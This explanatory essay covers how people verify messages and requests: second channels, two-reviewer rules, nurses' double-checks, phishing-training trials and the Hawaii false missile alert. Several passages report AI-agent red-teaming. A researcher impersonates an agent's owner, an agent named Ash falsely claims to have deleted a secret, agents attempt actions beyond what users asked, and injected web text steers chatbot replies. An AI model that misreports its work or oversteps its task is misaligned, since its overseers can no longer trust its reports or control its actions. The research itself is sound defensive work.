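Many services text a code to customers who log in, to check that whoever typed the password also has the phone. The service uses the code to verify the customer, but the customer can't use it to verify someone who phones and asks for it. Scammers take advantage of people who confuse the two. A scammer starts a login in the victim's name, the service texts the victim a code, and the scammer asks the victim to read it out "for verification". The victim thinks they are passing a security check, but sharing the code lets the scammer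 into the account. The FBI therefore tells people never to give such a code to anyone by email, text or encrypted app, and FINRA gives the same advice about phone calls.

Colleagues can use a different kind of code to check each other. Their authenticator apps hold the same secret key and compute a new number from it every 30 seconds, using the HMAC method that also protects messages between machines:

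```
code = HMAC(shared key, number of 30-second steps since 1970), shortened to six digits
```

The caller reads out the current code and the other person compares it with their own screen. A random guess has one chance in a million of being right, and an overheard code soon expires, so the app works like a word list that never runs out. Like the list, it is vulnerable if people ignore the order of speaking. A forger could phone Dana, get her code by posing as Eli, and repeat it to Eli on another line before the 30 seconds end.

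### Asking the person named on a document

When a document has a certificate or signature, the reader can ask the person it names whether they vouched for it. Such a check exposed a false court transcript in *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, which the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal decided on 12 August 2026. A father without a lawyer had appealed a parenting and child support order. The court's rules required him to file a transcript by a certified court reporter, and he declared that he had ordered one.

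Lynn Connors, a lawyer for the mother, noticed that the father's first transcript was incomplete, and the court let him file another. The transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature (Hopkins, *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*). Connors had ordered her own transcript from a different provider, and when she compared it with the father's second version, she found 39 discrepancies (Mach, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*, 2026). The father's version included testimony that the witness had not given and left out entire exchanges between the lawyers and the judge (Gardiner Roberts, *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal*, 2026).

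The comparison showed that the two texts differed, but some of the differences could have been innocent mistakes by either transcriber. Connors therefore also contacted the transcriber named on the father's copies, who said she had neither prepared nor certified them. The father then admitted using several AI tools. He claimed that one of them had, without his knowledge, copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer.

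Justice Robin Gogan held that his reasons made no difference, and the court dismissed the appeal. LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, quotes her description of his conduct as "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". She added that without diligent counsel, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record. Hopkins observes that nobody found the problem by examining the same document more closely.

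Someone who copies this method should look up the named person's contact details independently, because a forger can print his own phone number under a signature. The named person may also have a reason to disown a document they did sign. A separate record, such as the transcript Connors ordered, helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's word about the document. Getting one takes time and money, so it makes more sense for a court appeal than for a routine invoice.

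### When the confirmation is circular

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had their own email accounts and could use the chat service Discord. One researcher emailed two of the agents from his own address and claimed to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and that the agents should stop listening to the impostor. The agents suspected a trick and asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account answered "I am still me, your creator". Andy still controlled the account, so the agents were right to trust it, but anyone who had stolen it could have sent the same reply.

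People make a mistake when they answer an odd message from a friend's account with "Is this really you?", because whoever controls the account will say yes.

The researcher also offered the agents a photograph and answers to personal questions. The agents refused, and one replied that accepting evidence he had chosen would let him decide what counted as proof. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound but point out that it would also shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts. Andy could have prevented this by giving the agents a way to reach a trusted colleague outside email and Discord. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often have no access to such a person, so whoever sets them up needs to provide that access.

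### Asking a chatbot about its own message

Asking a chatbot whether a notice in its chat window is real does not provide a second channel, because the same model writes the reply. When Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for proof that it had reported itself, he received more false claims. If an attacker's text has entered the conversation through a web page, it remains there when the model answers and can influence that reply too.

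Opening a new conversation removes the attacker's text but doesn't give the model access to the developer's mail logs or staff decisions, so the model can still only guess whether the company sent a particular email. A rival company's chatbot has the same problem. If either one finds an official notice on the web, the notice is the evidence, and the user should open it on the developer's website instead of relying on a summary.

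Agents that can look things up may still report them wrongly. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash claimed to have deleted a secret by resetting its email account, but the data remained recoverable. Checking whether the secret was gone meant inspecting the stored data, because asking Ash again would only have produced another unverified report.

Better channels depend on what the message claims:

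| Message | Second channel | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Email in a developer's name about a charge | The customer's own billing page and card statement | Whether a very recent charge has yet to appear |
| Chatbot's claim that staff are reviewing a complaint | The developer's support desk, through its website | Whether a person or a program wrote the answer |
| Email announcing a change to an AI service | Notices on the developer's website | Whether the company has yet to post the notice |
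| Office agent's request to change a supplier's bank details | The supplier, on the number in the contract | Why the agent sent the request |

The billing page has to belong to an account the customer already had. If an attacker set up the account, as in the Push Security case, the page displays whatever the attacker entered.

A developer's support desk may use a chatbot for its first reply, possibly one that runs on the same model. That is acceptable if the chatbot reads the company's records and reports them correctly, but the user usually can't tell whether it has done either. For anything serious, it is worth asking for a case number and an answer from a staff member.

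Published notices can also help people identify some false messages without contacting the supposed sender. The FBI states that its Internet Crime Complaint Center never contacts people directly by phone, email or social media, so anyone who receives such a message in the center's name can reject it. The FBI adds that officers from its local offices may get in touch about a complaint. Someone who receives a call from a person claiming to be one of these officers should therefore phone that office to check. OpenAI similarly promises never to discuss customers' accounts over social media. A message that follows these rules could still be false.

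When a forum post claims to come from a runaway AI, readers have no second channel for checking with its author, because nobody had a way to reach the author beforehand. They can ask the developer named in the post, which may be able to tell from its logs whether its own servers produced the text. If the post claims that the model is running on a stranger's computer, the developer can't use those logs to confirm or rule out the story.

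## Review by two or more people under shared rules

After calling a known number, one person still has to decide what the answer means. That person may be in a hurry, may have misheard, or may want the message to be true. A second reviewer can catch some of the resulting mistakes, but will catch fewer if both people tend to make the same ones.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false messages and rejects 5% of genuine ones, and the office acts on a message only if both accept it. If a mistake by one reviewer doesn't change the chance that the other makes the same mistake, both will accept only 4% of false messages (0.20 × 0.20). But they will also both accept only 90.25% of genuine messages (0.95 × 0.95), so false rejections rise from 5% to 9.75%.

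Other rules give different results with the same reviewers:

| The office acts if | False messages accepted | Genuine messages rejected | False messages accepted if one in ten fools everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer accepts | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Both of two accept | 4% | 9.75% | 11% |
| At least one of two accepts | 36% | 0.25% | 29% |
| At least two of three accept | 10.4% | 0.7% | 13% |

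If a requester refused by one colleague can try another, the office is in effect acting on one acceptance out of two, a rule hardly any office would choose. Requiring two acceptances out of three leads to fewer false messages accepted and fewer genuine ones refused than relying on a single reviewer. However, it takes up a third person's time and lets through more than twice as many false messages as requiring two reviewers to both accept. Majority votes work best among people who are already good at the task, like the five practised readers who together misjudged only one of 300 articles when checking for AI writing.

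The last column drops the assumption of independence. One false message in ten now fools every reviewer, while each reviewer's overall miss rate stays at 20%. That leaves a miss rate of one in nine for the other false messages:

```
one reviewer:   0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9         = 0.20
both of two:    0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 × 1/9   = 0.11
```

Adding reviewers can't bring the share of false messages accepted below 10%. If ten people all had to accept a message, a tenth of the false ones would still get through, and the office would reject 40% of the genuine ones. For example, if a stranger's text arrives in an email from a developer's real server, it could fool everyone, since every reviewer who looks up the domain will find it on the company's list. The second reviewer is therefore much more useful if they check something other than the domain, such as the firm's own account records.

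The pair's extra false rejections also limit where it is worth using. In the office that receives 1,000 genuine notices and 10 forged ones in a year, one of these reviewers would accept two forgeries and reject 50 genuine notices on average. An independent pair would accept 0.4 forgeries and reject 97.5 genuine notices. The pair prevents 1.6 false acceptances but adds 47.5 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does at least 30 times as much harm as a false rejection. If one forgery in ten fools everybody, a false acceptance must do at least 53 times as much harm. Accepting a forged request for a payment or a password can easily do that much harm, but accepting most forged maintenance notices doesn't.

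### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals have used double-checks for decades, mainly to prevent medication errors. A nurse prepares a dose and a colleague checks it before the patient gets it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports observations showing that even where nurses carry out more than 90% of required checks, only about 1% of the checks are fully independent.

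At a children's hospital in Sydney, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Under hospital policy, 3,563 of those doses required a double-check, and nurses were not supposed to share details of the medicine beforehand. They followed that rule for 36 doses. For 3,296 others, one nurse gave the other a detail such as the name of the drug. Researchers call this priming, because a colleague who expects to see a certain drug is more likely to see it.

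The double-checks made no measurable difference to safety. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a full double-check. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes. The researchers saw only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether those worked better.

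Where double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. A check may work better when the person asking for it has a doubt. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In a later experiment, 82 nurses prepared medicines in a simulation with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second nurse who checked independently. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. The second check helped, but if each nurse had caught 66.3% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, two nurses would have caught 88.6%.

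Part of the shortfall came from nurses who relied on their partner. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught more errors alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and working in pairs didn't significantly increase the share of errors they caught overall. For experienced nurses, pairing raised that share from 63.2% to 82.5%. Someone who reviews a message with a colleague may also look less carefully because the colleague will check it too. Calling the reviews independent doesn't prevent this, so each reviewer should have to write down what they examined.

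*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order and finish her own check before looking at the first nurse's. In an office, this rules out the usual request, "This looks fine to me, can you confirm?"

### Whether reviewers should talk

Some experiments on lie detection suggest that reviewers should talk to each other, whereas the hospital evidence suggests they should keep quiet. *Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) compared individuals with groups that had to agree on whether a speaker was lying. In the first two experiments, people working alone or in groups of three watched ten videos of speakers making statements, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. Groups were correct 61.7% and 60.3% of the time, compared with about 53.6% for individuals in both experiments,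 according to Business Standard.

Adding up votes can't explain a gain of that size. If three people are each right 53.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right only 55% of the time. Klein and Epley tested the effect of discussion in a fourth experiment. Groups did better only when their members conferred before reaching a conclusion, according to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*.

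Even so, these groups were wrong about four times in ten. In the third experiment, which used contestants on a British game show with large cash prizes, groups were right 53.2% of the time, slightly better than chance, and individuals 48.7%. Two colleagues who discuss whether an email "sounds right" are doing much the same task. They shouldn't expect to reach the 80% accuracy that the pair calculation assumes for each reviewer, so they need evidence from outside the message.

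Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004) had students privately record judgments of ten videotaped speakers before deliberating in groups of six. The groups were better than individuals at recognising lies but not at recognising truths, and their members became more confident in their abilities. Recognising lies matters more for a rule meant to stop false messages, but the added confidence is a concern because it may exceed the gain in accuracy.

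The procedure in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, is closer to an office review because it used written text. Participants read 16 accounts of holidays, half of them invented. For each account, they wrote a verdict and a reason, read those of one, five, nine or thirteen other people, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.9% for those who saw thirteen other opinions. For those who saw just one, it rose from 65.3% to 66.3%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen accounts that people judged correctly about 60% of the time, so the other opinions were usually right. Two reviewers who have only the text may therefore gain little by exchanging opinions about it.

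Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, help explain why talking sometimes works and sometimes backfires. They put 250 students in groups of five and had each group decide by majority vote whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. In some sessions, members voted without communicating, while in others they could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes. The researchers then sorted the statements by how often people had been right about them before voting.

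| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, after chat | Group decisions correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chatting made individual votes more accurate at every level, but it made group decisions on easy statements less accurate. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, which is what the silent groups achieved. Members of the groups that chatted were right 81% of the time, so independent voting would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time, but these groups reached only 83%. After a chat, the five members mostly gave the same answer, so their vote was hardly more accurate than one member's. On hard statements, where most people started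 out wrong, chatting improved group decisions, because in silent groups the majority had outvoted the few who were right.

Talking therefore spreads knowledge among reviewers but makes their judgments less independent. To benefit from both discussion and independence, they can first examine the message separately and write down their verdicts, then talk to share any facts that only one of them found.

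The effect of discussion also depends on which decisions it can change. In the pair calculation, the two reviewers disagree on 32% of false messages. If the reviewer who accepts persuades the one who rejects in half of these cases, the pair accepts 4% + 16% = 20% of false messages, the same share as one reviewer alone. If discussion can turn an acceptance into a rejection but not the reverse, the pair accepts 4% or less. A reviewer should therefore have to present new evidence to overturn a colleague's rejection.

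### Reports from a whole workforce

When both reviewers must accept, one objection is enough to stop a message. A firm can extend this idea by letting any employee raise an alarm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun tested this in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 of them. About 21,000 employees had a button in their email program to report suspicious emails.

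Most people who received a fake didn't report it. Employees who used computers often in their work reported 22% of the fakes, and those who used them only for one specialised program reported 7.6%. But the first reports came quickly. About a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people in a firm of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one of them would very probably do so within five minutes.

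A low reporting rate matters less when many people receive the same email. If each of 100 people has a 7.6% chance of reporting it and they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.04%. If only one person receives it, that chance is 92.4%. Staff reports therefore work well against mass mailings but poorly against a message written for a single employee, like the invitation to the video call at Arup.

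The reports included many false alarms. Lain and colleagues give an average accuracy of 68%, but this seems to include reports of the company's own fakes. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless ones and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves 18% for anything dangerous. Still, an automatic filter sorted most reports, so staff had to decide only about 1.5 cases a day. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails.

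People kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study. Those who were told that they had caught a malicious or simulated email later reported more than those who were told only about their mistakes. A firm that wants staff to report suspicious emails should tell them when their reports were correct.

### When both reviewers want the same outcome

Firms often call a two-person requirement the four-eyes principle and use it to guard against dishonesty as well as mistakes. Laboratory evidence that it prevents dishonesty is mixed. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) used a bribery game in which either one person or two decided for the side offering the bribe. Having two people decide made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that adding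 a second person increased corrupt behaviour, and that the teams' chats were mostly about making money for themselves.

These games tested honesty, not the ability to spot a forgery, but they are a reason to consider what each reviewer stands to gain. If a message promises a discount that would help two salespeople meet their targets, both have a motive to believe it, so a second signature from the same team may add little. A reviewer from another department has less reason to hope the offer is real.

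### Two-person confirmation in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

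The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the obligations for this category of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It will not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check at login, because the Act's recitals exclude these from biometric identification.

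Article 14(5) has two features that a good rule for messages would share: nobody may act until both people have confirmed the identification, and they must confirm it separately. But it doesn't require them to use different evidence. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph could easily make the same mistake.

### A written rule

An office can turn this evidence into a short rule to keep beside the phone. The version below assumes the firm has at least three possible reviewers. A smaller firm could name an outside accountant or IT adviser as a reviewer.

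1. This rule covers any message that asks for a password, key or login code, a payment or new bank details, wider access to a system, or a change to security settings. It also covers any message that asks the recipient to hide it from colleagues. The apparent sender and the deadline make no difference.
2. Until two reviewers have accepted the message, nobody does what it asks, opens its links or replies. If the deadline passes first, the answer is no. Staff may still take precautions that they could have taken without the message, as long as they use their normal route.
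3. The recipient is the first reviewer. The second comes from a list that the firm keeps for this purpose, does not report to the first, and gains nothing from the request. The recipient shows the second reviewer the original message and gives no opinion on it.
4. The first reviewer contacts the claimed sender through a second channel and asks them to state the request. The second reviewer compares the request with the firm's own accounts and contracts and with the claimed sender's published rules.
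5. Each reviewer writes down "accept" or "stop", with the evidence and the time, before hearing the other's verdict. "I can't tell" counts as "stop".
6. The reviewers then compare what they found. Either may change an acceptance to a stop. Nobody may overrule a stop because of their rank.
7. A stop ends only when new evidence from outside the message answers the reason for it and the reviewer who made it agrees in writing. If that reviewer is away, a third person from the list may decide on the same terms. Further messages from the sender do not count as evidence.
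8. The log contains the original message, both first verdicts, the evidence for them, any change of verdict, and what the message later turned out to be.

The third item matters because reviewers must see the original, not the sender's description of it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) makes the same argument about approving AI agents' actions.

Under the fourth item, both reviewers decide whether the firm should act, but each starts from a different source. If the first judged only who sent the message and the second judged only whether the sender had the right to make the request, neither would notice the other's mistakes.

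The seventh item requires new evidence for an appeal, which prevents the appeal from undoing the rule. If a third person could settle every disagreement just by looking at the message and casting the deciding vote, the office would be acting on two acceptances out of three. With the reviewers from the pair calculation, its false acceptances would rise from 4% to 10.4%. Genuine senders can usually provide new evidence, so they still have a way to get their message accepted.

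Because the log keeps the first verdicts, the firm can also measure how often its reviewers are wrong. If it plants 100 false messages over time and each of two reviewers misses 20, about four should get past both if their errors are independent. If 11 get past both, the reviewers probably share a blind spot and should start looking at different evidence. The test should also include genuine messages, to measure false rejections.

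Writing the rule down won't guarantee that people follow it, especially when they are tired or someone senior wants an answer.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose Omar manages his firm's account with an AI developer. At 16:10 he gets an email headed "From the developer's security team". The sender claims that someone has broken into the firm's workspace, and that the developer will delete it unless Omar pastes the administrator key into a form by 16:30. The key is a secret code that lets anyone who has it add or remove members and create more keys. The sender also tells Omar not to tell anyone, because one of his colleagues is under investigation. The email comes from the developer's real support system and passes DMARC.

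The request for a key triggers the rule, and so does the demand for secrecy. Omar fetches Ruth from the finance department, who is next on the list, and the log runs as follows:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 16:12 | Ruth reads the original email on Omar's screen. Omar gives no opinion. |
| 16:14 | Omar phones the developer's account manager on the number in the contract. She tells him that the company is dealing with a security incident today. |
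| 16:19 | Omar's verdict: accept. The address is real and the account manager has confirmed the incident. |
| 16:21 | Ruth's verdict: stop. The developer's help pages tell customers never to share this key with anyone, including its staff. The firm's account shows no unusual activity. |
| 16:23 | They compare notes. Omar realises that the account manager did not mention the key. He changes his verdict to stop. |
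| 16:27 | Ruth has Omar replace the key on the settings page that the firm always uses. The old key stops working. |
| 16:30 | The deadline passes. Nobody has replied. |
| 16:34 | A second email arrives, headed "Final warning". It contains no new evidence, so the stop remains. |
| 17:20 | Omar reaches the developer's security desk through its website. The desk confirms the incident but has not asked any customer for a key. |
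| Next day | The developer finds that a stranger opened a support ticket in the firm's name and typed the message into it. Omar records it as false and warns his colleagues. |

Omar made a mistake even though he used a proper second channel. He should have asked the account manager to state the request. Instead, when the account manager truthfully told him about an incident, he took that as confirmation of everything in the email. If the office had required only one person to accept the message, Omar would have sent the key at 16:19.

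Ruth caught the mistake because she checked the help pages, which Omar had not done. If she had examined only the sender's address, she would have found, as Omar did, that it was real. If Omar had told her at the start that the account manager had confirmed the message, she might not have opened the help pages. Talking was useful after both had written down their verdicts, because Omar then noticed what the account manager had left out.

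Replacing the key was a precaution under the second item of the rule. It protects the firm if the break-in is real, and Omar could have done it on any other day. But programs that use the old key stop working until someone gives them the new one.

If the email had been genuine and the developer had shut the workspace at 16:30, the same steps would have left the firm without service for at least 50 minutes, until Omar reached the security desk. To lift her stop, Ruth would have needed the desk to confirm the request itself and explain why the rule on its help pages did not apply. Even then, Omar could have offered to replace the key instead of sending it. Deletion would have been much worse than a short interruption, so a firm that adopts this rule should keep its own copy of anything in the workspace that it can't do without.

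## Why reviewers skip or fail checks under pressure

A written rule protects an office only if people follow it when they are busy, tired or nervous about annoying a director. Some skip the check, like the employee at Arup who made 15 transfers before contacting head office. Others check the wrong thing, as Omar did when he confirmed the security incident but not the request for the key. Still others go ahead even after a check fails. In a 1960s hospital experiment, nurses set out to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label because a doctor had ordered it.

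Each failure needs its own remedy. Extra time may help someone who would otherwise skip a check, but not someone who spends it checking the wrong thing. A person who overrides a failed check already knows it failed and needs permission to act on that.

### Urgency

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 theology students to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those who were late. Half the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but the topic made no significant difference to whether they helped.

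Helping a stranger and checking an email both mean interrupting a task that somebody is waiting for, and a forger who sets a deadline creates the hurry on purpose. The two situations still differ, and 40 students is a small sample. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier phishing research in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* and report that multitasking severely impairs people's ability to detect fakes. They add that the effects of urgency and authority vary between workplaces, so a deadline won't make everyone careless.

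### A superior's order

Charles Hofling and colleagues described the hospital experiment in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966). A man phoned 22 nurses on their wards, introduced himself as Dr Smith and told them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The nurses didn't know him, the maximum daily dose on the label was 10 mg, and hospital rules forbade orders by phone. An observer stopped 21 of the nurses on their way to the patient. About half said afterwards that they had noticed the dose was too high, so they overrode the check, while the others had skipped it. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would not give the drug.

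Someone who gets an email from an unknown "head of security" at an AI developer is in a similar position, because the sender's title is the only reason to obey. The 1966 result may not hold in today's offices, since doctors had more power over nurses then and nobody had heard of the drug, Astroten. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with Valium, which nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues as usual. Only two of the 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose.

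Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson (2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails that an organisation had sent to 62,000 employees, and found that people were more likely to click when the email appealed to authority. The nine emails also differed in many other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Secrecy

A sender who asks for secrecy is asking the reader not to consult colleagues who might spot the fraud. Few experiments have tested the effect of this directly. The two hospital studies hint that consulting colleagues helps, since nurses who could do so mostly refused. But those nurses also knew the drug, so it's unclear how much access to colleagues mattered.

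Some genuine requests are confidential, such as those about an acquisition or a staff investigation. A firm can therefore name in advance one or two people whom staff may always consult, whatever a message says. A genuine sender loses little if one of them sees the request. Staff should also be able to consult them when an AI agent asks an employee to keep its request confidential.

### Repetition and fatigue

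The most direct evidence on messages from AI systems comes from the permission requests that agents send before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. However, 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

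Anthropic also had a research vendor run a study of 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through a session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and those who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early.

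People approve actions they should reject, even when they get few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Many of them may have thought the extra actions were reasonable, since 18 requests are unlikely to exhaust anyone.

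Many requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do (some cases involved both). A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A program that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as real consent.

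Rarity also makes people miss things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. An office that sees ten forgeries among 1,000 genuine notices has about the same rate. When a firm plants false messages to test its reviewers, it also makes forgeries less rare.

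### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the others had only the instruments. The aid was usually right, but when it missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, about two thirds of its users followed it, even though the instruments contradicted it and the students knew the instruments were always correct.

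The percentages come from students using a simple simulator, so they won't carry over to experienced staff reading email. But office workers face a similar situation when a mail filter or an AI assistant labels messages as safe. After 99 correct labels in a row, they have little reason to keep looking, and they check the hundredth message less carefully than they would with no label. The danger is greatest when the label covers less than people assume, as when a tick for a valid signature leads them to trust the text.

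### What phishing training achieves

Many firms respond to these pressures by training staff to recognise suspicious messages, but the largest randomised trial in a hospital setting gives little reason to rely on such training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the trial, in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group, each received a simulated phishing email in eight different months of 2023. The hospital group randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Those in the training groups who clicked on the link saw a page about phishing, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

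On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered much more:

| Subject of the simulated email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
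| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Few employees fell for the password email, which was the kind people expect from criminals. Almost a third, trained or not, fell for the one about vacation policy, which looked like routine office business. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

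One reason is that people spent little time on the training. Over half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish such exercises may already be more careful.

Two other studies also found that the benefit of training is small at best. Lain and colleagues trained half the employees in their 15-month study, and 801 of them fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 of the untrained employees. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees and estimated that clicking once, and then seeing the training page, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

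All three studies counted responses to fake emails, and a click doesn't always lead to a stolen password or a payment. None tested notices that claimed to come from an AI company. Still, an office would be unwise to assume that trained staff will recognise a false message. It should expect somebody to believe one and make sure that no one can send money or a key alone.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

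On 13 January 2018, one employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert systems, investigated, and its lawyer James Wiley presented the findings in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018).

The agency was running an unannounced drill at the change of shift. The night supervisor phoned the day shift, posing as the US military, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "This is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and wasn't in the room. Three officers heard the recording. The one at the alert terminal said in a written statement that he heard only "This is not a drill" and believed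 the attack was real. He refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators couldn't judge whether his account was true.

He chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test alert. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked "yes" because he was sure. The same question appeared for tests and live alerts, so it couldn't reveal the mistake. No rule required a colleague to confirm the alert.

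| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor plays the recording. |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, which doesn't remove the alert from phones that already have it. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter. |
| 8:24 | The governor shares it, having been unable to earlier because he didn't know his Twitter password. |
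| 8:30 | The agency reaches federal officials, who agree within 45 seconds on the type of correction to send. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert systems. |

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency knew within minutes that its January 2018 missile alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. It had not prepared a message for retracting a false alert. The state's investigator, Bruce Oliveira, found in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that staff also wrongly believed they had to consult federal officials before sending the correction.

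The same day, the agency announced a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts. Oliveira recommended that the software enforce it by requiring the supervisor's password. Nicole McGinnis of the FCC told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person had misunderstood the drill. That is probably right, provided the second officer had felt free to object.

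### When the second reviewer only agrees

A second reviewer who defers to the first adds little. If the second reviewer in the pair calculation copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, the pair accepts 12% of false messages instead of 4%.

Two reviewers can miss a problem without disagreeing. Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight task with two-person crews in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) and found that the crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow wrong advice. The more confident member can also mislead a pair. Asher Koriat (2012) simulated pairs by taking the answer of whichever person was more confident. This worked well on questions most people got right, but on questions most people got wrong, it was worse than relying on the better individual. The same problem arises with a skilful forgery, because most people misjudge it.

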